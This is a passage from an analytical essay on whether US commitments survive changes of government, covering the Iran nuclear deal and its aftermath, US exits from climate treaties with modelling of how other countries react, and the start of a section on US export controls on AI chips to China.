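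Defenders, such as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, answered that Iran could not build a bomb under these terms, either openly or by cheating. Iran's missiles and regional conduct were real problems, but they would be worse if it also had nuclear weapons. The White House complained in a fact sheet that the agreement at best delayed Iran, but delay was very valuable unless leaving the agreement would produce something better.

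Trump predicted that Iran's leaders would come to want a new and lasting deal after the United States left the agreement. More than eight years later there was no such deal, and Iran had accepted no new limits on its missiles or its allies. This counts heavily against the case for leaving, although it doesn't show that the original agreement would have worked after its limits expired.

### Iran's response

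Britain, France and Germany regretted the American decision and urged everyone to keep implementing the agreement, as Illinois Public Media's *Trump* (2018) reports. They could stay in it, but they could not give Iran most of the trade it had bargained for, because American sanctions also threatened foreign companies and large European firms chose the American market over the Iranian one. Keohane's idea that cooperation can survive without the dominant state works less well when that state can punish those who keep cooperating.

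The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) documents how Iran's compliance ended. Inspectors verified that Iran was implementing its commitments from 16 January 2016 to 8 May 2019, a year after Trump's announcement. Iran then abandoned them step by step, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped implementing them altogether. It began enriching uranium to 60 per cent that April. In June 2022 it had the IAEA's monitoring equipment removed, so inspectors permanently lost track of how many centrifuges it was making.

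In December 2024 Iran began feeding uranium enriched to 20 per cent into the centrifuges at Fordow that made 60 per cent material, which raised their output to more than 34 kilograms a month. By the IAEA's measure, about 42 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Fordow was producing enough for a bomb roughly every five weeks.

By 17 May 2025 Iran had 9,247.6 kilograms of enriched uranium, about 45 times what the agreement allowed. This included 408.6 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons according to *Iran Builds Up Near Weapons-Grade Uranium Stockpile Despite Nuclear Talks* (Norman, 2025). The IAEA later put the 60 per cent stock just before the June attacks at 440.9 kilograms.

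### What the sequence can prove

The American withdrawal almost certainly led to the breaches that began in 2019. Iran had kept to the main limits for more than three years, and had stated in the agreement that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop complying. That warning is better evidence of its motives than what its officials said later. Iran could respond quickly because it had stored its spare centrifuges instead of destroying them.

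Iran's later steps are harder to attribute to the exit alone. In December 2020, after assassins killed Iran's best-known nuclear weapons scientist, its parliament passed a law requiring more enrichment and fewer inspections unless sanctions ended. Iran started enriching uranium to 60 per cent in April 2021, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel. By then Joe Biden was president and wanted to restore the agreement, but he kept most of Trump's sanctions while the two sides negotiated, and the talks failed.

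We also can't tell from this sequence what Iran would have done if the agreement had stayed in force. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, so it might have cheated later or waited for the limits to expire. But the limits on enrichment level and stockpile would have lasted until January 2031. Without the US exit, Iran would probably not have had hundreds of kilograms of near-weapons-grade uranium in 2025.

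Iran may have wanted the uranium partly as a bargaining chip, which would fit its pattern of moving in steps, and had not necessarily decided to build a bomb. The danger grew either way, because a later government could use the same uranium for weapons.

### The return of UN sanctions and the 2026 war

On 13 June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites while Iran and the second Trump administration were still negotiating. The United States then bombed nuclear sites too. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It later let inspectors into undamaged facilities but kept them out of the bombed ones.

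That September the UN sanctions returned through a mechanism known as snapback. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* let any state in the agreement complain of serious non-compliance. The sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia could normally veto sanctions on Iran, but under snapback any permanent member could veto the resolution needed to keep them lifted.

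The Trump administration had tried to use snapback in 2020, but most Council members held that the United States had given up the right by leaving the agreement. Britain, France and Germany still had that right, and they used it weeks before it was due to expire in October 2025. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, they acted because Iran had not begun direct talks with Washington, fully restored cooperation with the IAEA or explained what had happened to its uranium. Iran responded by halting a new inspection arrangement.

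American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February 2026 without reaching a deal, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The heaviest fighting died down in April, and the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war in June. The ceasefire collapsed in July, and the two countries were still exchanging strikes in November.

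The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that month but still could not enter the bombed sites. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors could not establish the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms. Before June 2025, they had inspected Iranian facilities almost daily.

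The attacks damaged Iran's enrichment plants, so they may have lengthened its breakout time. Nobody outside Iran can now estimate that time with much confidence, because it depends on how much of the enriched uranium survived and whether Iran still has working centrifuges. The US exit probably made the wars more likely by leading to the stockpile that the attackers wanted to eliminate. Israel might have attacked anyway, since it also feared Iran's missiles and was already fighting Iran's allies.

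### Can a democracy bind its next government?

Many political scientists have thought that democracies make unusually credible promises. One reason is audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for publicly committing to something and then backing down. If voters punish broken promises, foreign governments have more reason to believe a leader's commitments. Another reason is legislative approval, which shows that support for an agreement extends beyond one leader.

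Audience costs depend on voters noticing that a leader has broken a commitment. In a December 2010 poll, taken shortly before the Senate voted on New START, 83 per cent of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the treaty.

The political penalties for breaking a promise also fall on the leader who made it, and a successor may have promised voters the opposite. Trump was keeping a campaign promise when he left the Iran agreement (Finnegan 2018, *Trump announces US withdrawing from Iran nuclear deal*). In his announcement he said, "When I make promises, I keep them." The White House's *What They Are Saying* (2018) includes praise from the Republican leaders of both houses of Congress. Staying in might have hurt him more with his own supporters than leaving did.

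The longer an agreement lasts, the greater the risk that a new president will cancel it. Iran's limits were to last until 2031, a period with four American presidential elections. If each election had a one-in-twenty chance of producing a president who would cancel the agreement, the agreement would have had about an 81 per cent chance of surviving all four. If the chance at each election were one in four, the agreement's chance of survival would fall to about 32 per cent. Polarisation raises the risk because an agreement that only one party supports becomes a target for the other.

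Elections alone do not explain the reversal. Britain, France and Germany all changed leaders after 2015 and stayed in the agreement until Iran had far exceeded its limits. They gave up less by staying, because the sanctions they had lifted were less powerful than America's, but their main parties also never campaigned on leaving.

### Treaties and executive agreements

A president can use presidential powers or existing laws to make an executive agreement without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs, and a later president can usually cancel it just as easily. The Iran agreement was weaker than an executive agreement because the Obama administration treated it as a political commitment that was not legally binding. Its text called the measures "voluntary". In March 2015, before the final terms were settled, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next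 president could revoke such a deal.

Obama had little choice if he wanted an agreement, because he could not have found the 67 Senate votes needed to approve a treaty. That September, 58 of the 100 senators voted to advance a resolution rejecting the agreement, two short of the number they needed.

A treaty would have been politically harder to leave, but perhaps not legally harder. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, and later presidents left both without another Senate vote. Still, each treaty lasted about thirty years. Trump also stayed in New START, a treaty he inherited from Obama, throughout his first term, but left the Iran agreement in his second year.

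That comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that Senate approval helps protect an agreement. An agreement that can win two thirds of the Senate already has support in both parties, and that support may be what protects it. Trump also viewed Russia and Iran differently. The Paris climate agreement, which the United States has repeatedly joined and left, shows the same weakness of commitments that rest on a president's decision.

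### Why hawks win approval more easily

Republican presidents have generally found it easier than Democrats to get arms treaties through the Senate. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, explain this with a model in which a president knows more than most senators about whether a rival will keep its word. If a country spends a share m of its resources on its military and its rival spends a share n, the result is worth

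(1 − m) + g × m / (m + n)

to a politician in that country. The first part is what remains for other uses. The second is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing over, and g says how much the politician values it. Hawks have a higher g than doves.

Suppose both countries spend 25 per cent and a treaty would cut both to 16 per cent. With a g of 0.64 for a dovish president and 1.44 for a hawkish one, the results are:

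| | No treaty | Both countries cut | The rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Hawk | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.40 |

The hawk gains from the treaty only if the rival keeps it, whereas the dove gains even if the rival cheats, because the dove wanted to spend less anyway. Senators can therefore infer from a hawk's signature that the rival is probably trustworthy, but they learn very little from a dove's.

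A dovish president can solve this by winning over a well-informed, hawkish senator whom others trust. In return, the president usually agrees to more spending on weapons that the treaty does not cover, a concession that Kreps and colleagues call a ratification premium. Other senators can still learn from an endorsement won this way, because a hawk would demand much more to support an unsafe treaty.

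The two most recent arms treaties fit the model well. George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia took five months to negotiate and had almost no verification of its own, yet no senator voted against it. Obama's New START had detailed inspections, but he had to promise $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons, and still only 32 per cent of the Republicans who voted supported it. Relations with Russia had worsened between the two treaties, which could explain some of the opposition. Kreps and colleagues also acknowledge that senators who distrust a treaty are hard to tell apart from those who only want to deny the president a victory.

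In the model, polarisation raises the premium, so Democratic presidents have more reason to avoid the Senate and use executive agreements. Foreign governments then get more promises that a successor can easily cancel. Treaties signed by hawks are not guaranteed to last either. Republican presidents both signed and ended the ABM and INF treaties.

### Do other governments now discount American promises?

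Iran clearly doubted that the United States would stay in a restored agreement. In the talks of 2021 and 2022, it asked for a guarantee that no future president would leave the agreement again, and the Biden administration replied that it could not bind its successors. The two sides also disagreed about which sanctions to lift and about an IAEA investigation, so the missing guarantee was probably only one reason the talks failed. Iran may also have exaggerated its doubts to get better terms.

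But Iran negotiated again in 2025 and 2026, with the same president who had left the first agreement. It evidently thought an American promise was still worth something, or that refusing to talk was more dangerous. It now has another reason for distrust, because it has twice come under attack during negotiations. Iran told the IAEA that inspections could not resume until the American military threat had gone, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). A treaty with Senate approval would not by itself remove Iran's fear of attack.

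The evidence on how the withdrawal affected other countries is weaker. Trump argued that leaving would make American threats more believable, and noted that his secretary of state was traveling to North Korea to prepare a summit. Trump met Kim Jong Un the next month, so the withdrawal did not stop North Korea from talking. North Korea kept its nuclear weapons, but it had strong reasons to keep them regardless of the Iran agreement.

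A government that doubts an American promise can still make a deal, but it has reason to offer only concessions it can reverse. Iran's storage of its centrifuges was one such concession, whether or not Iran planned it that way. Reversible concessions make an agreement easier to reach, but they also make it quicker to undo and give the agreement's American opponents a better argument for leaving.

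## The United States in and out of climate agreements

In 2001 the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding limits on greenhouse gases. It has since joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice. In February 2026 it gave notice that it would leave the 1992 UN climate convention, the parent treaty of both. Almost every other country has stayed in. It is harder to tell whether those countries would have cut their emissions more if the United States had stayed too.

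### Binding targets and voluntary pledges

Carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it is emitted, so cutting emissions is a public good. Suppose replacing a coal plant costs a country 10 units and prevents 50 units of damage worldwide. If a tenth of that damage would have fallen on the country itself, it gains only 5 units, so it keeps the plant and hopes that others act. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) cites the economist Robert Stavins's estimate that almost every country's climate policies cost it more than it gets back.

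In 1997, governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol to try to solve this problem with legal obligations. Industrialised countries had to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels, on average, by 2008–2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country decide how much to cut its greenhouse gas emissions. Countries have to submit a new plan every five years and report on their progress, but they face no penalty for missing their own targets. According to Defense One's *Trump’s Paris Decision Hurts More than the Climate* (2017), this voluntary approach allowed China and India to sign.

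Countries' first pledges under the Paris Agreement were too weak to keep warming below 2°C, its main goal. The agreement can therefore succeed only if countries keep raising their pledges, and many of its supporters hoped that each would do so as it saw others doing the same. American policy could matter a lot to whether this happens, even though the agreement does not legally depend on it.

### Washington's changes of mind

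In July 1997, before negotiators had finished writing the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any climate agreement that set targets for the United States but not for developing countries, or that would seriously harm the American economy. President Bill Clinton signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. If Al Gore had won the 2000 election, he probably would not have found the 67 Senate votes needed to approve it either, although he might have cut emissions in other ways.

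Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement without Senate approval by treating it as imposing no binding legal obligations on the United States. As with the Iran agreement, a later president could then leave without asking Congress. Donald Trump announced the first exit in June 2017, but the agreement's rules delayed it until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. Joe Biden rejoined in 2021. Trump began the second exit on his first day back in office, and it took effect on 27 January 2026.

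Leaving the UN convention goes further. The Senate approved the convention by 92 votes to 0 in 1992. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that the United States is the only country ever to announce its withdrawal from it. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the formal notice to the other members, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026).

This exit may be harder to reverse, because only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. Some American legal scholars think a future president could rejoin on the basis of the Senate's 1992 vote, but no court has ruled on this. Joanna Depledge, who studies the negotiations at the University of Cambridge, told Carbon Brief that rejoining would take a new Senate vote and that she sees no way for the United States to return. If she is right, the next Democratic president could cut American emissions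 but could not rejoin either agreement without Republican support.

### American emissions

The United States has emitted about 440 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide since 1850, nearly a quarter of the world total, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026). The country is now the second-largest emitter, after China. Biden had pledged to cut emissions to 61 to 66 per cent below 2005 levels by 2035, but the Trump administration has dropped the effort.

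*The Consequences of Unilateral Withdrawals from the Paris Agreement* (Larch and Wanner, 2022) uses a model of world trade to estimate the effects of each country's departure. It reports 140 simulations, each with a different country leaving. In every simulation, the remaining countries meet their 2030 targets by taxing carbon, while the country that leaves has no climate policy.

| | United States leaves | China leaves |
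|---|---|---|
| The country's own target for cuts below its expected 2030 emissions | 47% | 11.3% |
| Share of the planned world reduction lost with that target | 31.8% | 11.9% |
| Further share lost through leakage | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| Total share lost | 38.2% | 24.1% |

Leakage is the extra emissions that cuts in some countries cause elsewhere. When most of the world burns less coal, oil and gas, fuel gets cheaper, and the country without a carbon tax burns more of it. In the American case, the other countries still deliver 68.2 per cent of the planned reduction, but higher US emissions cancel 9.4 per cent of what they save. This equals 6.4 per cent of the planned reduction, the figure shown in the table.

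The US figure is so large mainly because the American target was much more ambitious than China's. The assumptions about fuel matter less. The total loss ranges from 34.6 to 43.6 per cent, depending on how strongly fuel producers respond to lower prices.

These numbers compare a United States that meets its target with one that does nothing, so they overstate the effect of the decision to leave. A president could have stayed in the Paris Agreement, repealed the same domestic policies and missed the target without penalty. A president who wanted to meet the target might also have failed, since Congress and the courts can block climate policies. The withdrawal and the higher emissions both result from electing a president who opposes climate policy, and the withdrawal itself probably causes very little of the rise in emissions.

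The first exit supports this reading. Urpelainen and Van de Graaf (2018) argued in *United States non-cooperation and the Paris agreement* that US emissions were unlikely to rise even without new federal climate policies. Emissions were roughly flat from 2016 until the pandemic, well short of the cuts the country had promised.

### Climate finance

Rich countries have promised to help poorer ones pay for clean energy and for adapting to floods, droughts and other effects of warming. Urpelainen and Van de Graaf thought the loss of American funding endangered the agreement more than the loss of American emissions cuts.

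Some of the money is easy to replace. The United States used to pay about 22 per cent of the core budget of the UN body that runs the climate talks, or about $4 million in 2017. The billionaire Michael Bloomberg and other donors have promised to cover the gap. Other governments gave more to the UN's climate science panel when Trump cut US funding for it in 2017.

The larger sums have been much harder to replace. Obama promised $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which finances projects in developing countries, and Trump withheld the last $2 billion in his first term. In his second term, Trump cancelled $4 billion of pledges to the fund and gave up the American seat on its board. The Biden administration had reported more than $11 billion of climate finance for 2024.

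Other countries have not made up the difference. At the climate summit in November 2026, governments pledged about $50 million to the Adaptation Fund, another UN fund for poorer countries, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). The fund is seeking at least $1.2 billion for 2026–2029, or about $300 million a year. Countries agreed in 2025 to triple adaptation finance by 2035 but still have not settled on the starting amount, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

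European governments have also contributed to the shortfall by cutting foreign aid while spending more on defence, partly because of Russia and partly because they doubt American protection. Finance also affects emissions, because some developing countries have promised deeper emissions cuts only if they receive help. If the money does not come, they can emit more without breaking their pledges.

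### How others might react: a model

Sælen, Hovi and colleagues, in *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement* (2020), built a computer model in which 162 actors, including the European Union as a single one, repeatedly set new pledges. In simplified form, each follows the rule

pledge = w + r × (P + D) / 2

where w is the cut the country would make whatever others do. P is what the others promise, discounted by how far the country trusts them, and D is what it believes they have already delivered. Both are averages in which bigger emitters count for more. The reciprocity parameter r, between 0 and 1, resembles Richardson's reaction coefficient, except that here a strong reaction is good for the world as long as others are cutting.

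Suppose the United States accounts for 15 per cent of the emissions that other countries look at, and replaces a fully trusted cut of 10 percentage points with no cut. P and D each fall by 1.5 points. If r is 0.5, every other country lowers its pledge by 0.75 points, then lowers it further because the others have done so, for a total drop of about 1.3 points. If r is 0.9, the total drop is about 5.7 points.

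Sælen and colleagues ran the model with just over a million combinations of settings and looked for those that kept emissions within a budget for 2°C. They compared a United States that never left with one that resumed Obama's policies after one or two Trump terms, starting its cuts four or ten years late.

| | Within budget if countries never weaken pledges | Within budget if they may weaken them |
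|---|---|---|
| The United States stays | 0.64% | 0.47% |
| Its cuts start four years late | 0.33% | 0.23% |
| Its cuts start ten years late | 0.12% | 0.08% |

The percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities, because nobody knows which settings are realistic. With every setting in the middle of its range, world emissions rise throughout the century and the American exit has little effect. The exit has the most effect when countries respond strongly to one another, which is also when the Paris Agreement has its best chance of success. In one of these more hopeful runs, from around 2040 the exit prevents more emissions cuts in other countries than in the United States.

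In the model, Trump's two terms were assumed to be consecutive. The United States actually returned between them and then left again, which may have damaged trust more than consecutive terms would have. If Trump serves only one term in the model, the United States has no credibility until 2029, when reviewers have checked its first emissions cuts. The second exit began in 2025, four years earlier.

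### Evidence from surveys

Sælen and colleagues had no way to measure reciprocity, so they assumed a value for r. Tingley and Tomz had already looked for evidence of reciprocity in public opinion. In a 2009 poll of the United States and twelve European countries, an average of 79 per cent of people wanted their side to do as much as it could about climate change even if others did less. In a World Bank poll of sixteen mostly developing countries, 86 per cent wanted their country to act whether or not the others reached an agreement.

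They then asked 708 American adults how the United States should change its fossil fuel use if most other countries changed theirs, and scored the answers from −100 (use a lot more) to 100 (use a lot less). The average was 53 if other countries changed nothing, 64 if they cut a little and above 70 if they cut a lot. It did not fall when other countries increased their use. About as many people wanted the United States to compensate by using less as wanted it to use more too.

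If governments behave in the same way, an American exit would not lead others to abandon their policies, but it would remove an incentive to do more. That could still weaken the Paris Agreement, which depends on countries raising their pledges. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* supports the idea that a good example helps. In its experiments in ten major emitting countries, public support for ambitious policy rose when a foreign government made an unconditional pledge, but not when the pledge was conditional.

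Tingley and Tomz also asked respondents about a country that had promised to cut its fossil fuel use but then greatly increased it. Only 3 per cent wanted the United States to burn more fuel in response, but 37 per cent wanted to cut off trade. When the country had made its promise in a treaty, support for cutting off trade rose to 51 per cent. People may be more willing to punish a polluter than to copy it. But few governments would want to stop trading with the United States, so this kind of punishment is probably least effective against the leading state.

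The experiment has other limits. The respondents came from an online work platform and were more left-wing than Americans in general. They were also Americans reacting to other countries, while the open question here is how other countries react to the United States. Voters who approve of climate action in a survey may still punish a government that raises fuel prices.

### After the rejection of Kyoto

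The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after countries responsible for 55 per cent of the industrialised world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent and Russia for about 17. When the United States refused to ratify, Russia gained a veto, because the remaining countries could reach only 47 per cent without it. Russia used this veto to bargain. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin promised to speed up ratification. The protocol took effect in February 2005.

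The other members saved the treaty, but it covered less of the world's emissions over time. Canada announced in 2011 that it was leaving, and its ministers pointed out that Kyoto bound neither the United States nor China. Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in but took no targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020.

Canada also had its own reason to leave, since its emissions were far above its target and complying would have required paying for reductions in other countries. China's rapid growth had also made a treaty without Chinese targets look much less useful. The American absence probably contributed to the later departures, because Canadian companies compete closely with American ones, but the ten-year gap suggests that the absence was not enough by itself.

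China and India stayed in the Kyoto Protocol after 2001, but the treaty did not require them to cut emissions. The International Affairs Blog calls their support "cheap" for this reason. Their decision to stay is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave under the Paris Agreement.

### After the first exit from Paris

No other country left the Paris Agreement during Trump's first term. Some researchers had named Turkey, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia as the most likely to follow the United States. Turkey had not yet ratified the agreement, but did so in 2021 and hosted the UN climate summit in 2026.

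Several large economies also promised more. The European Union adopted a goal of net-zero emissions by 2050, and in September 2020 China promised carbon neutrality by 2060. Japan and South Korea announced goals for 2050 that October. All of these promises came before Biden was elected president.

The timing of these pledges is evidence against the fear that other governments would copy the exit, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a promise for 2050 or 2060 requires very little of a government in its first years. Biden was also ahead in the polls in autumn 2020, so governments may have expected the United States to return. Climate Strategies had suggested earlier that the long delay before the formal exit would weaken its effect as a signal, whereas Bush's rejection of Kyoto took effect at once.

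The clearest sign of American influence came in November 2014, a year before the Paris Agreement, when Obama and Xi Jinping announced their national climate goals together. China said for the first time that its emissions would peak around 2030. The joint announcement made it easier to bring other developing countries into the agreement. China had its own reasons to act, including severe urban air pollution, but it might have promised less, or later, without an American partner.

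Luke Kemp, a specialist in climate negotiations, argued in *Why the Paris climate agreement might be better off without the US* (Kemp, 2017) that a hostile Trump administration could do more damage inside the agreement than outside it. A member can block decisions, which usually need everyone's consent, and can show others that ignoring a target has no consequences.

A leading state can also obstruct agreements from outside them. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened governments and negotiators with tariffs and visa restrictions if they backed a plan to cut emissions from shipping. The countries involved then delayed the plan. The United States was still a member of the UN shipping agency at the time, so the episode partly supports Kemp's argument. But the United States can use tariffs and visa restrictions whichever organisations it belongs to.

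### After the second exit

The retreat since 2025 looks wider. Gelles and Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, list several examples:

- The European Union has softened its targets for ending sales of petrol cars and weakened some rules on methane.
- Canada has dropped its carbon charge on consumers and a planned limit on emissions from oil and gas.
- New Zealand has sharply lowered its methane target.
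- Brazil has moved to expand offshore oil drilling.

Britain and Japan have continued with their plans. Nepal's finance minister told Gelles and Friedman that when the United States withdraws, "other countries also retreat".

Each government also had domestic reasons. Canada's carbon charge was unpopular well before Trump returned, and New Zealand's methane comes mostly from farming, one of its main export industries. European carmakers were losing business to Chinese electric cars. Trump's tariffs may have mattered more than his climate diplomacy, because they made governments more anxious about industrial costs. If so, the United States still influenced these governments, but rejoining the Paris Agreement would not remove that influence.

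China has not taken over American leadership of the talks, although it has promised more than before. In September 2025 Xi pledged to bring emissions 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035, the first time China had promised an actual reduction. Many analysts had hoped for a much larger cut. The news agency InfoQuest reported that China hosted a ministerial meeting in Brussels with the European Union and Canada in June 2026, and that its environment minister said the absence of some countries would not slow the process. This arrangement is close to the small group of powers that Snidal thought could replace a single leader.

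The group was divided at the next summit, in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. The United States sent no delegation for the second year running. The Turkish and Australian hosts proposed a general political agreement. The European Union, Britain and several countries at high risk from climate change rejected it because it made no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for the failure and write that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weak promises on finance. Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to a separate decision on cutting emissions.

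Sue Biniaz, a former US negotiator who helped design the Paris Agreement, told Carbon Brief that the United States had often acted as a broker and that its absence could make agreement harder. A delegation from a supportive administration might have found a compromise in Antalya, or brought money that made one easier, but one sent by Trump would more likely have sided with Saudi Arabia. So the American election result probably mattered much more there than the decision to leave.

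The talks still produced 46 decisions, including one that moved the Adaptation Fund from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. About 80 countries also backed a voluntary goal for electricity to supply 35 per cent of the energy consumers use by 2035. The institutions have survived without the leading state, as Keohane would have expected, but they have been much less successful at getting their members to do more.

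### Does cheap clean technology matter more?

Depledge thinks that an American exit ten years earlier would have been a serious threat, but that the climate treaties have "already done their job". She thinks the world is well on its way to a lower-carbon economy, and that the American retreat will slow this shift but not reverse it. Urpelainen and Van de Graaf made a similar argument about the first exit, saying that countries now pursue climate policies mainly for domestic reasons.

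The cost of electricity from new solar farms fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023, largely because Chinese factories made panels on an enormous scale. In the coal plant example, a country that gains 5 units from replacing the plant will not spend 10 to do so. If cheaper panels bring the extra cost down to 3, the country will replace the plant for its own benefit, whatever the United States does.

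Chinese companies also have a strong interest in selling this equipment abroad. At the Antalya summit, Turkey signed a memorandum with China for about $15 billion of renewable energy. An importing country can want cheaper power or less dependence on foreign fuel without caring much about the climate. *The consequences of non-participation in the Paris Agreement* (2024), a later version of Larch and Wanner's study, finds that most countries would gain very little by staying out, which may also help explain why so few have followed the United States.

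But clean power is cheap only for some uses, and it does much less to cut emissions from cattle, cement or long flights. Countries can add solar farms to meet new demand while keeping their coal plants, and AP reports that world emissions have continued to rise each year despite the Paris Agreement. Cheaper clean energy also reduces demand for fossil fuels, which lowers their price and encourages anyone without a climate policy to burn more.

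Governments helped make solar power cheap. The United States paid for much of the early research, Germany subsidised buyers, and China supported its manufacturers. Technology probably now affects how fast countries switch to clean electricity more than American membership in climate agreements does. American policy may still matter a great deal for technologies at the stage solar power had reached thirty years ago, such as ways to make steel and cement without emissions.

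### From a few tenths of a degree to a catastrophe

In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries fully carried out their pledges. It estimated that the American withdrawal from Paris would add about 0.1°C to the lower projection. The text that failed in Antalya acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5°C, the more ambitious Paris goal.

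A simple calculation shows where a figure of that size could come from. The UN's climate science panel estimates that every 1,000 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. The United States emits roughly 5 billion tons a year and the world about 40 billion.

| Change | Extra carbon dioxide (billion tons) | Extra warming |
|---|---|---|
| The United States reaches zero emissions ten years late | 50 | 0.02°C |
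| It stays at today's level until 2100 instead of falling steadily to zero by 2050 | 310 | 0.14°C |
| The whole world reaches zero ten years late | 400 | 0.18°C |

A temporary American delay has a very small direct effect. The effect is much larger if the delay becomes permanent or if the rest of the world slows down too. The ten-year world delay is roughly what Sælen and colleagues found for a two-term exit in their run with the strongest reciprocity, which is an extreme case. The record since 2017 suggests a weaker reaction from other countries.

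None of these changes would cause a global catastrophe by itself. The economist R. Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that warming of 4.1°C would cause about 83 million extra deaths by 2100, about a tenth of the roughly 800 million that would count as a global catastrophe. His estimate covers deaths from heat and cold but leaves out famine, floods, disease and war, which are more likely to cause a much larger number of deaths.

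The danger lies mostly in warming beyond the central projection, since the climate may be more sensitive than scientists expect. If projected warming follows a bell curve centred on 2.8°C with a standard deviation of 0.6°C, the chance of passing 4°C is about 2.3 per cent. Adding 0.14°C to the average raises that chance to about 3.9 per cent, so a small increase in the average makes extreme warming about 1.7 times as likely. Adding 0.02°C raises it only to about 2.5 per cent. The standard deviation is an assumption, but any bell curve gives a similar pattern.

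Even 4°C of warming would probably kill hundreds of millions of people only if several things went wrong together, such as failed harvests in more than one major farming region, governments that stopped exporting food, and wars over the remaining food. Some of the countries most exposed to heat and water shortages, including India and Pakistan, have nuclear weapons. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much an extra tenth of a degree adds to the chance of such a war.

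Climate policy also leaves more time for correction than nuclear policy does. A later American government can cut emissions, and other countries can do more in the meantime, although the carbon dioxide already in the air will keep the planet warmer for centuries. But AP quotes scientists and former leaders who fear that the world is close to several tipping points, thresholds beyond which damage such as the loss of coral reefs becomes irreversible. If a tipping point lies just above the present temperature, a delay of a few years could matter more than one would expect from the averages.

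## US controls on AI chips and China's response

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow China's progress in artificial intelligence by denying it the most powerful computer chips. In late 2026 China had far less computing power than the United States, but its best AI models were only about six months behind. Supporters of the controls hope they give American companies time to make AI safe. Critics expect them to push China into making its own chips and to turn AI development into an arms race.

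### Why chips are a point of control

Companies train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, using the computing power ("compute") of tens of thousands of specialised chips. The other ingredients of a model are hard to keep from a rival, because researchers publish ideas and change jobs, and anyone who obtains software or data can copy it for almost nothing.

Chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. Nvidia of the United States designs most of the best ones, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. All three use American technology, which gives the United States a legal basis for controlling exports from other countries too. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the AI company Anthropic, called chips and the tools to make them the "most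 significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. The United States had no such advantage in its nuclear talks with Vietnam, which could buy reactors elsewhere.

### From the 2022 rules to the H200

The October 2022 rules required companies to get a licence before sending China chips that could both calculate and exchange data with other chips very fast. They also restricted the equipment for making advanced chips and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce them.

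Nvidia soon offered China chips with slower connections, which the rules allowed. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test and relied mainly on "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, giving it a score of 15,832, more than three times the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about 2,400, for China.

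In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to get data quickly enough. The next month, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have capped the number of advanced chips most countries could buy.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. In April it had blocked sales of the H20, a chip well below the US export limit, but it allowed them again in July. In December Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is far above the limit and has the same score as the H100, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

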